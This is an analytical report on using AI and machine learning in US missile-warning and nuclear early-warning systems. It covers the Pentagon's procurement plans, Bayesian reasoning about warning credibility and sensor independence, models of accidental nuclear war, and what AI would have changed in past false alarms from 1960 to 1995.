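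DIU complained that operators have to coordinate manually between isolated systems, and asked for software to link all 13 Mission Deltas, the Space Force's operational units. This appears to be the request behind Hydra. Hydra's stated purpose is tactical, but it could affect the warning network because one of the units, Mission Delta 4, runs missile warning. Replacing manual coordination with automatic messages may save more time than a more capable model would, and it needs no machine learning.

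Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, needs software to collect tracks from sensors on land, at sea and in space and to assign interceptors to them. A smaller US network, C2BMC, already combines satellite and radar tracks and passes them to interceptor units. Guillot, who commands both NORAD and Northern Command, told the Senate that Northern Command drives Golden Dome's operational requirements, but he did not describe the command software. In January 2026, Northern Command set up Joint Task Force-Gold to get the new defences into operation as they arrive. Machine learning would help assign many interceptors to many targets in seconds, but it is unclear how much the designers plan to use it.

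### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The most ambitious public plan is DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request, which Peck reported in September. DIU asks companies for AI software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would detect and classify events, attribute them to an actor or type of weapon, and continuously update its models of how foreign weapons perform. It would also store several years of data so that analysts could compare new events with earlier ones.

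DIU wants visual displays for people and, for other computers, a direct data connection that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows." Each output should include a confidence score, the reasoning behind it, and a record of where the underlying data came from (its provenance). That record would let officers see when an alert that looks like a fresh measurement rests on an old intelligence report, as long as the display shows the record clearly and they have time to read it.

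The software may take at most five seconds, and preferably two, to process new data and display the result. This limit applies from when the data arrive, so it excludes any delay in the satellite, the relay stations or the software that formed the track. How much a few seconds matter depends on the rest of the decision timeline.

The software would probably work mainly on finished tracks, reports and selected images, because the normal load DIU expects is far too small for a continuous feed of raw images. That load is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly one compressed high-definition video stream. An uncompressed image of 2048 by 2048 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, takes up about 8.4 megabytes, so one sensor sending such an image every second would produce about 500 megabytes a minute. The required peak capacity of about 5 gigabytes a minute would be enough for only about ten such sensors.

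DIU sets a numerical limit for delay but none for missed threats or false alarms. It prefers companies that can show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, but does not say how large the improvements should be. It also does not require calibrated confidence scores, so alerts marked 90% certain might be right much less often. A company could therefore meet the delay limit with software that often gives wrong answers with high confidence. The government would have to catch this in its own evaluation, for which DIU requires documentation of the models and the training and test data.

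Alerts should support three workflows, which DIU calls analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and automated. As engineers usually use these terms, an analyst in the loop has to approve each result before the next step. A human on the loop supervises, and the system proceeds unless that person intervenes. In an automated workflow, the output triggers the next step without anyone checking it.

DIU does not specify which decisions each mode would cover. If an automated alert only pointed another sensor at a suspicious object, a mistake would waste only a little sensor time. An automated alert that went straight into a warning for the president would seem to break Strategic Command's promise to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing a decision on nuclear use. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning, so missile defence is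 the likelier first user. But DIU wants the software to connect easily with other command systems, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract for other parts of the Pentagon without a new competition.

DIU also favours products that can retrain and redeploy their models automatically. That would help the software keep up with new missiles, but after each retraining, operators would be using a model that differs from the one the government evaluated. To have test results that apply to the model in use, the government would have to repeat its tests after every update, including on the rare cases that matter most.

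Companies had until September 24, 2026 to respond. No award seems to have been announced by early December, which is not surprising after ten weeks. The Hydra contracts are for a separate project. The Synthesis Engine is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not yet of AI's capabilities.

### The costs of connection

Old equipment limits where modern models can run. NORAD has to upgrade its data centres before it can use AI widely. Engineers can update a satellite's software but can't replace its computer after launch, so a satellite that lasts 15 years may end its life with a processor far too weak for current models. The low-orbit satellites are less affected because the Pentagon plans to replace each one after about five years. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture",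 according to Mishra and Reiner. That wording suggests the nuclear systems still contained little modern machine learning.

Secrecy also limits data sharing. Some agencies have sensors that were built for other purposes but would help with missile defence. ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* quotes Devin Elder, a manager at Northrop Grumman, as saying in March 2026 that these agencies "don't necessarily want to share raw data", partly because of classification. Northrop sells fusion software and would benefit from more sharing, but the obstacle he describes is familiar.

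Merging can make the secrecy problem worse. A merged product normally takes the classification of its most secret input, so one top-secret report could hide an otherwise ordinary track from an operator or ally without the right clearance. The software could produce a separate version for each classification level, but then two officers might see different confidence scores for the same event. Secrecy also limits testing. DIU requires companies to demonstrate their software in an unclassified environment, although the finished system would handle classified reports, so a good demonstration will be only partial evidence of how the software performs on real data.

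More connections also give intruders more ways in. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 300 data sources independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The harm depends on how much one source can change the final picture. If the software requires agreement from sources that share no equipment, one compromised source may do little harm.

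The network's layout also affects the risk. Connecting 13 units directly to one another takes 78 links, while connecting each to a common layer takes 13. The common layer is much easier to build and monitor, but a fault or an intruder there could affect every unit at once. A network that keeps working after losing a node protects against lost data, but it could still pass on false data as reliably as true data.

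GAO reports that four cybersecurity tests of the new high-orbit satellites in 2025 found nothing significant. The Space Development Agency had no further cybersecurity tests planned for the new low-orbit satellites that relay data, which GAO warns could increase the risk if the software changes. This gap seems worth closing because frequent software changes are one of the main attractions of the new systems.

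Missile defence and nuclear warning increasingly rely on the same sensors, but they differ in which errors they can tolerate. A missile defence crew may prefer a fast, uncertain track, because firing at nothing wastes money but firing too late fails to stop the missile. A false report of a nuclear attack could be catastrophic. If both missions share a detection threshold, a setting that suits missile defence could send more false tracks into the nuclear warning system. Hayes identified the same kind of problem with regional warning. Designers can reduce it by sharing the sensor data but keeping separate thresholds, software and release rules for each mission. They would lose some of the savings from a common system, but that seems worthwhile for nuclear warning.

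Sharing sensors also gives an adversary a reason to attack them in a conventional war. An enemy that blinded a satellite to get its missiles past Golden Dome would also weaken nuclear warning, even if it did not intend to use nuclear weapons. Having many satellites helps, because losing one leaves a smaller gap.

### Allies, Russia and China

Mission Delta 4 warns international partners as well as American forces, according to Space Operations Command. In December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing warning data on North Korean missiles in real time. An ally's radar can add a view from a useful direction, often closer to the launch. But an ally's report may also be based on American satellite data, in which case it does not independently confirm the American warning.

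Canada is the United States' closest partner, but relations between the two governments have worsened. Forecast International reports that the Pentagon suspended its participation in the two countries' Permanent Joint Board on Defense in May 2026. Canada still plans to spend tens of billions of dollars modernising NORAD, and there is no public sign that the dispute has interrupted the exchange of warning data. If that exchange stopped, radar coverage would have gaps that fusion software could not fill.

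Much less is known about the equivalent Russian and Chinese networks. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system, but it is unclear what software that involves or whether the two countries exchange live data. Neither country is publicly known to use machine learning to merge warning data, although both could do so without announcing it.

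## How far a warning can be believed

An officer who receives a warning of attack needs to know how likely the attack is to be real. That depends on both the sensors' accuracy and the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before any sensor reported. Because nuclear attacks are extremely rare, even a very accurate system can produce warnings that are nearly all false.

### Bayes' rule for a warning

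Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate on days without an attack. A correct alarm occurs on a fraction p × d of days, and a false alarm on a fraction (1 − p) × f. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore:

chance of attack, given an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the CIA experimented with it decades ago to judge the likelihood of events such as a surprise attack.

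Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. A false alarm here means a false warning of attack, not a false track. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the sensor would raise about 100 false alarms and would very probably detect the one attack expected in that time. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1%, even though the sensor is right on 99.9% of days.

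The assumed base rate is about 0.4% a year. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren puts the expected probability of nuclear war over a 66-year period above 50%, or roughly 1% a year. But that estimate includes wars that begin by accident or grow out of a conventional war, so it can't be used directly as the base rate for a surprise attack.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × d/f

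The multiplier d/f is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.99/0.001, or 990. It turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 1 to 101. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would multiply it by ten.

Real sensors give more than a yes or no. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* points out that readings such as brightness and size vary continuously. Each reading has its own likelihood ratio, which machine learning could estimate well from many examples.

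If the second sensor should also have detected the attack but reports nothing, the odds that the attack is real fall about a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this reasoning to Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. For missile warning, a radar's silence counts as evidence only once the missile should have risen above the radar's horizon.

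How credible a warning must be depends on the response it would trigger. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model assigns each type of alert a penalty and a required lead time, and compares these with the penalty for missing an attack. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as calling an unnecessary conference, a 0.1% chance of attack is enough to justify the conference. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is therefore more than enough to call a conference, but far too weak a basis for launching missiles.

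### Two sensors and the faults they share

The argument for dual phenomenology is that a second sensor's agreement makes a warning much more credible. If two equally accurate sensors with fully independent errors both report an attack, multiplying the prior odds by 990 twice gives odds of about 9.8 to 1, or a 91% chance of attack.

If both sensors had to agree, they would report only 98% of attacks. Accepting an alarm from either would catch 99.99%, but would produce twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

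The 91% figure depends on independence. A common-cause error is one fault that misleads both sensors, or the programs that process their data. A faulty clock signal could do this, as could a bad software update or a faulty computer that handles messages from both. If a share c of each sensor's false alarms strikes both at once, then on a day without an attack:

chance of a double false alarm = c × f + ((1 − c) × f)²

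The squared term covers coincidences between unrelated faults, which are very rare. Even a small c makes the other term much larger.

| Share of false alarms that strike both sensors | Average time between double false alarms | Chance that a double alarm is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 years | 91% |
| 1% | 250 years | 47% |
| 10% | 27 years | 9% |
| All | 2.7 years | 1% |

The independence of the two sensors matters more than the accuracy of either one. If they share 10% of their false alarms, perfect detection would still leave the chance that a warning reflects a real attack at about 9%, and so would removing every false alarm that affects only one sensor. To get back to 91%, engineers would have to cut all false alarms, including the shared ones, a hundredfold.

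Officers can also require the two reports to agree on time and place. This rules out most false alarms that coincide by chance, and with fully independent sensors it would raise confidence in the warning well above 99%. But a shared fault may well produce matching reports, so if shared faults cause 1% of false alarms, confidence would rise only from 47% to just under 50%.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still contribute to the same false alarm. A radar can expose a false alarm caused by sunlight glinting off a cloud, because the glint gives no radar echo. But a research rocket has a hot plume and a solid body, so an infrared sensor and a radar would both correctly detect it. If officers or software then mistook it for an attack, the error would be in the interpretation, and a second sensor would not necessarily correct it.

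### What AI could do to independence

When one neural network processes both the infrared and the radar data, its report counts as a single alarm. If the network raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is 1%, regardless of how many sensors supply its data.

The network might do much better than that, because it could learn which combinations of readings occur only in real attacks. But to match two independent sensors, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm in a million days. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3 million days of data without a false alarm, or 8,200 years. Showing that two separate sensors each stay below one false alarm in 1,000 days would take about eight years. Engineers can therefore build a very reliable system from separate chains that they can test, provided they have good reason to believe that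 the chains fail independently.

Using a separate network for each sensor does not guarantee that the networks' errors will be independent. If both networks learned from the same simulations, their training has the same gaps. For example, if the simulations of peacetime never included several space rockets launched close together, the infrared network could mistake the rockets' plumes for a missile salvo, and the radar network could make the same mistake about the rising objects. Both networks would then be wrong even though the sensors worked perfectly. Sharing labels or adapting one pretrained model for both sensors could have a similar effect.

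Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often learned warning programs would fail together, so the right value of c for them is unknown. It is also harder to work out in advance than for older software, where engineers can look for shared assumptions by comparing two sets of written rules. Learned models have no such rules, and Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that making them more transparent currently reduces their performance to some extent.

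Several designs would keep more of the independence:

| Design | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each sensor, with different developers and training data | The two chains meet only when officers compare their conclusions | Two development and testing programmes, and the loss of faint signals that only combined data reveal |
| A learned model for one sensor and rule-based software for the other | Programs built in different ways are less likely to share a fault | One sensor gains nothing from machine learning |
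| A combined model for tracking, with separate infrared and radar chains for confirmation | The combined model can't count as a second witness | Duplicate computing, and disagreements that officers have to settle quickly |
| Rule-based software beside a learned model on the same sensor | A check on the model, though not on the sensor | Upkeep of old software, and more missed attacks if both programs have to agree |

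Saltini thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow functions with redundancy and human oversight built in, so that the system keeps working if one part fails. Such redundancy protects mainly against breakdowns. A backup trained on the same data as the main model could still repeat the same false alarm.

The combined tracker with separate confirmation looks like the best compromise for nuclear warning. It keeps most of the benefit of fusion for finding and following missiles, and the extra computing costs little compared with a satellite. Separate training data are harder to obtain because a government has limited intelligence about a foreign missile, so two contractors may build their simulations from the same guesses.

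Testing can put some upper limit on how often the two chains share a fault. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of false alarms occur in both chains, engineers would need about 300 false alarms, none of them shared. At one false alarm every 1,000 days, a sensor would take about 800 years to produce that many, so engineers would have to use lower-level errors such as false tracks, or run both chains on difficult simulated cases and count how often they fail together. An independent team would need to write those cases, because otherwise they could leave out the same situations as the training data.

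### What "90% confidence" has to mean

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated system reports "attack, 90%", nine out of ten such alerts are real attacks. The 90% is not the share of attacks that the system detects, or the share of all its answers that are correct.

A neural network's score usually reflects the mix of examples it was trained on. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 90% then means that the evidence raises the odds of an attack from even to 9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 9. If attacks happen on 1 day in 100,000, as in the example, the same evidence makes the chance of an attack about 1 in 11,000. For that chance to be 90%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 900,000, which corresponds to a score of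 99.9999% on the balanced mix.

Developers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but nobody does. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) treats this uncertainty as a central difficulty, because the probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". With two sensors and a 1% share of common faults, a double alarm would be 90% likely to be real if the base rate were 1 in 10,000, but only 8% likely if it were 1 in a million. A screen that showed only 47% would hide that range.

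Experts disagree widely about the chance of a nuclear attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London during the following month. Their answers spanned about seven orders of magnitude. Carnegie then held three workshops in which 36 experts judged how hypothetical crises might escalate. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. Some of that gap has little practical importance, since one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both mean that a strike is effectively ruled out. But the experts also disagreed widely within the range of probabilities that matters for policy.

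A warning system's "90%" can't be checked directly, because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack. Parts of it can be checked:

- Armies fire real missiles all the time, so engineers can test whether events labelled "missile, 90%" were missiles nine times out of ten. They can do the same for missile type and impact point.
- Long peacetime records show how often the system gives a high score when there is no attack. This tests the false alarm side of the likelihood ratio.
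- Simulated attacks test the detection side, but only as well as the simulation resembles a real attack.

False alarms in peacetime can also show that a system is overconfident. If a well-calibrated system issued three separate "attack, 90%" alerts, the chance that all three were false would be 1 in 1,000. But the absence of such alerts does not show that a system is well calibrated, because the system might be unable to recognise an attack.

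It would be more honest to word an alert in terms of what engineers can measure, such as "data like these appear about once in 20 years of peacetime". Officers could then combine that rate with their own view of how likely an attack is.

### The base rate in a crisis

An attack is more likely during a confrontation than on a quiet day, and Bayes' rule requires anyone who uses it to take this into account. Suppose that a crisis raises the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 a day to 1 in 1,000, with the same sensors as before:

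| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% shared | 47% | 99% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 91% | 99.9% |

The same data from two sensors that are not fully independent indicate a probable false alarm in one column and a probable attack in the other. The sensors are identical in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed base rate of attack.

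Sensors may also produce more false alarms in a crisis, because forces hold more exercises, adversaries jam more signals and operators may raise the sensitivity of their equipment. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% for two sensors with a 10% share would fall to about 48%. A system that raised the base rate in a crisis but kept its peacetime false alarm rate would therefore overstate the probability of an attack.

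American procedure once made a crude adjustment of this kind. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who reported that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so a positive indication from either type of sensor would be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

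In the example, counting intelligence as equal to a sensor multiplies the odds of attack by 990, which amounts to assuming a daily chance of attack of about 1 in 100. Few crises could justify this assumption, because a country that faced that risk every day for a month would have about a one in four chance of being attacked.

Experts disagree about whether software should make the adjustment itself. Blum and Paté-Cornell favour a formal model that updates its estimates of the adversary's intentions and plans as each signal arrives. An analyst still supplies the judgements, but the model keeps the arithmetic consistent, which frightened people may fail to do. A system that ignored the crisis would also be slow to recognise a real attack. Blair objects that a tense political situation could combine with one false alarm to convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

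The base rate can also mislead if the intelligence behind it partly comes from the same satellites that raise the alarm, because the system then counts one piece of evidence twice, as fusion software can with a missile's position. The estimate can also refer to the wrong event. Carnegie cites a report that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. That estimate was conditional and concerned battlefield use, so software that used it as the base rate for an attack on North America would have been badly wrong.

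Alarming signs may also be common in crises that end peacefully. Carnegie's experts thought that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before the fighting had killed another 100 people. They listed many reasons for an alert other than planning an attack, including pressuring the other side and protecting the forces from destruction. There have been too few nuclear crises for a model to learn how much weight to give such an alert.

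The safest arrangement would be for people to set the base rate and for the display to show the result under several values. An officer who sees "9% in calm conditions, 91% if an attack is 100 times likelier than usual" can tell that the conclusion depends more on the political situation than on the radar data.

### Models of false warning and accidental war

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate how often a false warning would lead a country to launch. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four American launch policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, its method calculates the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond because its command system had malfunctioned or the attack had destroyed too many weapons.

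Paté-Cornell and Neu's model traces information from satellites and radars through communication links and computers, and includes the steps for authorising a launch. They use it to examine how both errors change as a country moves away from launch on impact. Waiting for an explosion rules out mistakes caused by sensors alone, but risks losing the means to respond. They describe their treatment of how many weapons would survive as very crude, so the model is more useful for showing the trade-off than for choosing a policy.

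In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD false alarm data that if the superpowers launched on warning, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Barrett and colleagues built on this work to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to happen together for an accident to occur. In its simplest form:

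mistaken launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that officers take one to the leader × chance that the leader launches

The model adds up such terms for calm periods and crises. In a crisis, it also counts an alarm from one sensor if nobody has explained it before the leader must decide. If explanations take y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained is e^(−w/y). The model's central value for y is 3.5 minutes. An apparent land-based missile attack on the United States leaves the leader about 20 minutes, so the chance is about 0.3%. An apparent submarine attack leaves about three minutes, which raises the chance to 40%.

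| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences over a possible attack seen by one sensor | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD data, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | NORAD data, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in 1995, without a launch |
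| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No known cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. The estimated chance of a mistaken launch each year had a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Hellman, using a different method, had estimated the chance of nuclear deterrence failing from any cause at around 1% a year.

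About half of the mean risk came from crises, although the inputs imply that crises take up less than 0.2% of the time. The average yearly chance of a crisis is about 2.7%, so a 1% yearly risk of mistaken launch from crises implies that more than a third of them would end in one. That seems far too high, largely because the model assumes that a leader in a crisis is as likely as not to launch on a serious false alarm.

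The model also shows that a formal estimate may understate the benefit of better software. Reducing false alarms lowered the modelled risk less than proportionally. If n false alarms have all stopped short of the leader, the model's average estimate of the chance of the next one reaching the leader is 1/(n + 2). This is 3.1% with 30 past alarms and 5.9% with 15, so halving the number of alarms nearly doubles the estimated danger of each. A classifier that removed false alarms would actually make the system safer if it left the procedures for handling the rest unchanged, but there would be less experience to show that those procedures work.

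Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to specific values. Their false alarm data cover only seven years and were three decades old in 2013, because NORAD had stopped releasing such figures. The absence of accidental war is also a weak check on the estimates, since 37 years without one gives statistical grounds for rejecting only those above about 8% a year.

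They also assume that Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones, which Podvig (2025) gives reason to doubt in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Soviet leaders could respond to an alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Under that procedure, a false alarm alone would not have led to a launch, so the model probably overstates the Soviet part of the risk. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a response to reliable data on a missile launch, but Podvig thinks the basic operations have probably stayed the same.

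*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett), covers 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin, including several kinds of false alarm. Governments do not seem to regularly use anything better. In 2016 the research organisation RAND reported that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

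## Past false alarms and what AI would have changed

Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems produced at least five well-known false alarms of nuclear attack. We know roughly what caused each one, so we can ask which uses of AI would have helped: filtering out false tracks, checking equipment for faults, combining sensors, or taking account of political and military context. Hindsight makes this test too easy, since anyone who knows the cause of an alarm can imagine a program that would have caught it.

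In 1960 and 1983, sensors detected something natural and software mistook it for missiles. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly, but false data appeared inside the warning system. In 1995, radar detected a real rocket and people misjudged its purpose.

| False alarm | What happened | AI that could have helped | AI that could have failed or done harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, October 1960 | A radar detected the moon | A filter trained on echoes from the moon | A filter trained without them |
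| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data appeared on live displays | A comparison of the displays with the original sensor data | A program trained to recognise attacks |
| NORAD, May and June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | A check for inconsistent messages | A program that merged the conflicting messages into one picture |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | A satellite detected sunlight on clouds | A filter trained on reflected sunlight | A program that raised the odds of attack because relations were tense |
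| Russia, January 1995 | A radar detected a research rocket | A program that matched the rocket to Norway's launch notice | Better detection or fusion, which would have confirmed a real rocket |

### How often officers had to confer

After the 1980 alarms, two US senators investigated the warning system. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published these counts:

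| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conference to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which brings in the president | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, officers evaluated a possible threat about every two and a half days. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* that the yearly number of these evaluations ranged from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983.

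GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a further threat assessment conference on June 6, 1980. That entry is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alarm did not reach that level.

In the senators' figures, nearly all of the roughly 3,850 display conferences began with a sensor detection or a change to the sensors. Only two of these events, or about one in 1,900, led to a threat assessment conference. False information from NORAD's computers and communications equipment caused the other two threat assessment conferences, although NORAD estimated that such faults occurred just two or three times a year. The numbers are small and NORAD had kept no records of these faults before June 1980, but the figures suggest that false data inside the system were much rarer than misleading detections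 and much more likely to alarm senior officers. A false-track filter would not remove such data because it works only on detections.

No comparable recent figures are public.

### Natural and orbiting objects mistaken for missiles

On October 5, 1960, the early warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, says the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, because nobody had considered the moon when specifying how it should behave. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says only that people quickly understood the report was false, and doesn't give a time or the 99.9% figure.

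A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, compared with less than 0.03 seconds for a missile 4,000 km away. But if a radar sends many pulses a second, its software can match a late echo from an old pulse to a newer one, which is probably why the moon seemed close. A learned filter could have made the same mistake as the rules unless its training data included moon echoes. A rule for rejecting those echoes would have been simpler, since astronomers can calculate the moon's position years ahead.

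In 1960 there was no second type of sensor to consult. At the end of that decade, the United States was still preparing to deploy its infrared warning satellites.

In another radar error, on October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a phone call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

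Software could have compared the radar track with the predicted paths of known objects in orbit. NORAD catalogued more than 4,000 of them, but GAO found that NORAD tracked most of them with less accurate methods because its computers were not powerful enough. More computing power would have helped, with or without machine learning, though the last orbits of a falling object are hard to predict.

The satellite false alarm of September 26, 1983 is the best argument for using machine learning to filter warnings. The Soviet system reported five American intercontinental missiles after a satellite detected sunlight reflected off clouds. According to bidt, the false alert passed the prescribed checks. A program trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have identified the cause.

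Training examples would have been scarce. The system was new, so its operators had few recordings, and these did not cover every season and sun angle. A filter trained on so little data might have labelled the reflections as missiles and given the duty officer another reason to believe the alarm.

Fusion with radar would not have helped at first, because early warning radars detect an intercontinental missile only about 15 minutes after launch, by Borning's estimate. A second satellite watching from another angle could have shown much sooner that the signal was a reflection, but that is a hardware improvement.

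The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI to "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". Tamburrini (2023) objects in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that launch data are scarce, that neural networks make mistakes no person would make, and that checking their answers could use up the time they save. The last objection is weaker against a program that only flags reasons to doubt an alert. If such a program had labelled the 1983 alert as possible sunlight, the officer could have checked the sun's position relative to the satellite.

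### False data inside the warning system

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the warning did not fit their other data. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board.

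Software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its data somehow moved onto the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Archive says newspapers distorted what happened when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test facility that cost $16 million.

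A modern program trained to recognise attacks would probably have made this false alarm worse. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the displays showed the unmistakable signatures of an all-out attack. Developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train the program on simulations. A simulated attack that leaked into the live system would match the training data better than a real attack would, and the program might report it with very high confidence.

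A fusion program could have failed in the same way. If the test scenario included consistent infrared and radar tracks, a program that received both from NORAD's computers would have found that they agreed. Officers recognised the error because some sensor data reached them without passing through those computers. A program could check the computers' output against that data in well under a second, but only if it also received the data by a separate route.

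The alarms of 1980 began with a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent messages to other command posts to test the lines. They had the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

- On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers recognised the error immediately and took no action.
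- On June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too, and later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.
- On June 6, the fault recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

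Borning says officers cancelled the June 3 alert after just over three minutes, but Brown's timings, written down within days of the alert, are probably more reliable. Long before the alert ended, officers had decided that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

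Better analysis of the sensor data would have made no difference. The chip was in equipment that prepared messages after the main computers had finished their analysis, so the messages would have contained the same false numbers even if those computers had run a perfect classifier. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack.

The best remedy was an error check, a technique older than machine learning. The sender commonly calculates a check number from a message's contents and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result reveals an error. Borning points out that NORAD's messages had no such protection. The check number would have had to come from the original data, because one calculated after the chip had changed the digits would have matched the false message. NORAD later added such checks, along with programs that followed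 each message through its preparation and a display of the messages it was sending. It also stopped using blank attack reports to test the lines.

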